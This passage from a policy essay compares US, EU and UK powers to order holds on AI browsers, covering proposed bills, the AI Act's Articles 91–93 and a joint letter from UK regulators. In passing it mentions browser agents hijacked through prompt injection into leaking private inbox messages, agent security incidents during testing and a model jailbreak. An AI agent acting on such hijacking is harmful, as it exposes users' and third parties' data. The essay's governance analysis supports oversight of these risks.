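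Perplexity and Microsoft are not among the six, though both offer AI browsers. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. On 16 September, more than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, had asked Senate leaders for something stronger. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), called for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

### Three proposals in Congress

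*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would give the US government clearer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | Use against a flaw in AI browsers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block a model, but makers would have no binding standard to meet |
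| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | A check before sale, but on the model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Better access to evidence, and possibly compensation for outsiders |

An earlier, bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan was an original cosponsor, so her revision is a notable change in her approach to state law.

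All three proposals focus on models, but much of the danger from an AI browser comes from what its maker connects to the model. A start-up could build an insecure browser on a model that the government had already approved. SAFE AI's liability rule comes closest to addressing this, because it might help someone whose private message leaked from a friend's inbox, though lawyers would have to argue about whether a hijacked agent's action was "unintended" under the rule.

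Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR's approval requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement in one respect, since a published process is easier to challenge than a private request. But none of the proposals is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take another 18 months to start.

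Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act deals more directly with consumer products. According to its summary, the bill would require an agent with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning loyally and carefully on the user's behalf (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). That would be a useful standard for judging AI browsers, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to take a product off the market.

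### The European Commission

The European Commission has the broadest formal power over AI models. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), it may ask a provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

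The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and test a model under Article 92. Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. Under Article 93, if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. This is a better way to settle the matter than the private talks over Fable 5, because it ends in a formal decision. But Article 93 sets no technical test for ending a hold, so the quality of the promise would depend on what the Commission and the provider negotiated.

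*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 providers later that month. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

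The AI Office has not ordered a hold. *EU Questions OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Agent Security Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by October the office had asked both companies about their security practices, outside evaluations and monitoring. The questions concern incidents during testing, and it is unsettled whether the EU AI Act applies before a model reaches the market. That doubt would not arise for an AI browser that people already use.

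The harder issue is that Article 93 applies to models, and restricting one model wouldn't stop a browser from switching to another. The Commission would also have to show why the flaw should be attributed to the model when better browser protections might contain it. A narrower option would be to restrict supplying a model to unprotected browser agents. The word "restrict" may allow this, though no one has tested that reading.

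The AI Office can also supervise an AI system when the same company built both the system and its underlying model. That probably covers the ChatGPT app, Gemini in Chrome and Claude for Chrome, but not Comet when it runs on another company's model. But few of the AI Act's duties for ordinary consumer systems concern hijacking, so this power is of limited help until the Cyber Resilience Act's main rules apply in December 2027.

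The Commission is independent of American AI companies but has its own political interests. It wants a stronger European AI industry, and most of the companies it would restrict are American. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, which could make the Commission too cautious and make a justified hold look like part of a trade dispute.

### The UK regulators' letter

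In the UK, the power to act is divided among four regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 16 November 2026 they published a joint letter to ministers about personal AI agents, which also set out what they expect from firms launching them (DRCF, 2026).

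According to the accounts KBY Technologies draws on, the regulators wrote that several such agents would soon launch and that some firms had not been open with them. They expect firms to meet their legal duties before launch and to protect users from fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They also wrote that they would not hesitate to use their powers.

The letter creates no new rules. It follows the DRCF's 30 October statement on how existing law applies to these agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The letter is therefore an advance warning rather than a hold, but it moves some of the work to before launch, when a delay affects users least.

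The FCA has perhaps the most useful power, because it can require companies to get its permission. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies may come under financial regulation when their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026) adds that a company can't avoid this by calling itself just a technology provider. The FCA could withhold or limit permission for the payment function, much as California restricted Waymo on freeways, but it has no similar power over an agent that only reads email.

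The Information Commission can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, which might cover the inbox. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A single retail assistant could concern all four regulators, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). This overlap brings more expertise but also lets each regulator wait for another to act first.

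The regulators are also under pressure to support growth. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* emphasises that regulation should enable innovation. In January 2025, ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK. Neither fact shows that the regulators would avoid a justified hold, but a company facing one could argue to ministers that it would harm growth and innovation.

### How the candidates compare

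The ratings below are judgements about a hold on AI browsers, and some would change for another product.

| Candidate | Legal power or control | Technical skill | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, over its own product | High | Best | Low | Hours | Mostly to shareholders |
| App store or browser maker | Strong, over what it distributes | High | Fair | Low where it sells an agent | Days | Limited, through competition law |
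| Employers and banks | Only over their own systems | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Days | To owners and customers |
| Insurers | None, but can refuse cover | Mixed | Good on claims | Mixed | Months | To insurance regulators |
| Outside researchers | None | High | Limited to outside tests | Mixed | Weeks | Mainly through reputation |
| FTC | Good, one company at a time | Fair | Good, can demand documents | Fair | Months or longer | Courts and Congress |
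| CISA | Strong, within civilian agencies | High | Good | Fair | Days | Congress |
| Commerce Department | Strong over exports, weak at home | High, through CAISI | Good | Low | Hours | Weak so far |
| European Commission | Strong over models | Growing | Good, can demand access | Fair | Probably months | EU courts |
| UK regulators | Strong in parts | Mixed | Good | Fair | Weeks or months | Courts and Parliament |

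Those who could order a hold fastest tend to have the worst conflicts of interest. A developer can stop an agent in hours but has a reason not to. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in hours without first having to convince anyone outside the government.

### One decision maker or three

In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department issued the order, tested the safeguards and decided when to lift the controls. This was quick, and everyone knew whom to ask, but nobody with separate authority checked whether the jailbreak justified the order.

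Alternatively, researchers could test the products, a regulator could decide whether to order a hold, and a court could review the order. American aviation separates some of these jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to ground a plane. The board can therefore criticise the regulator without having to defend an earlier decision of its own.

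Suppose a regulator receives ten serious reports a year, and four of them justify a hold. Acting alone under public pressure, it orders those four holds and three mistaken ones. An independent test would prevent two of the mistaken holds but also fail to confirm one of the four real dangers. The split arrangement is better if two mistaken holds do more harm than one missed danger. That is plausible when a hold would shut down a whole product, but much less plausible when it would only keep agents out of people's inboxes.

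The other objection is delay, which a regulator could reduce by ordering a narrow hold of, say, 14 days once two research teams have reproduced an attack, and extending it only if an independent assessor confirms the flaw. Courts can also act quickly. In 2010, a judge blocked the deepwater drilling moratorium 15 days after companies sued.

The researchers would need some protection from pressure both to clear a product and to hold it. Makers could pay for the tests through a common levy, with the regulator choosing the testers, so that no company hires its own examiner. Testers should not sell a product that a hold would make more attractive. The court would check that the regulator had evidence about every product covered, had considered lesser measures, and had written an exit test that a maker could understand. It wouldn't need to be an expert in prompt injection to do this.

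The EU already has most of this arrangement for models. Independent experts can evaluate models for the AI Office, according to a recital of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Providers have procedural rights before the Commission acts, and EU courts can then review its decisions. In the United States, the nearest equivalent would be for the FTC to take independent test results to a federal judge and ask for a temporary order against one browser maker.

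The UK could probably set up a system for ordering holds soonest for AI products that handle payments. Its AI Security Institute can test agents but can't give companies orders. The FCA can restrict a regulated firm, and a tribunal can review the FCA's decision. Protecting inboxes would also require the Information Commission, and the regulators would have to agree in advance which of them acts first.
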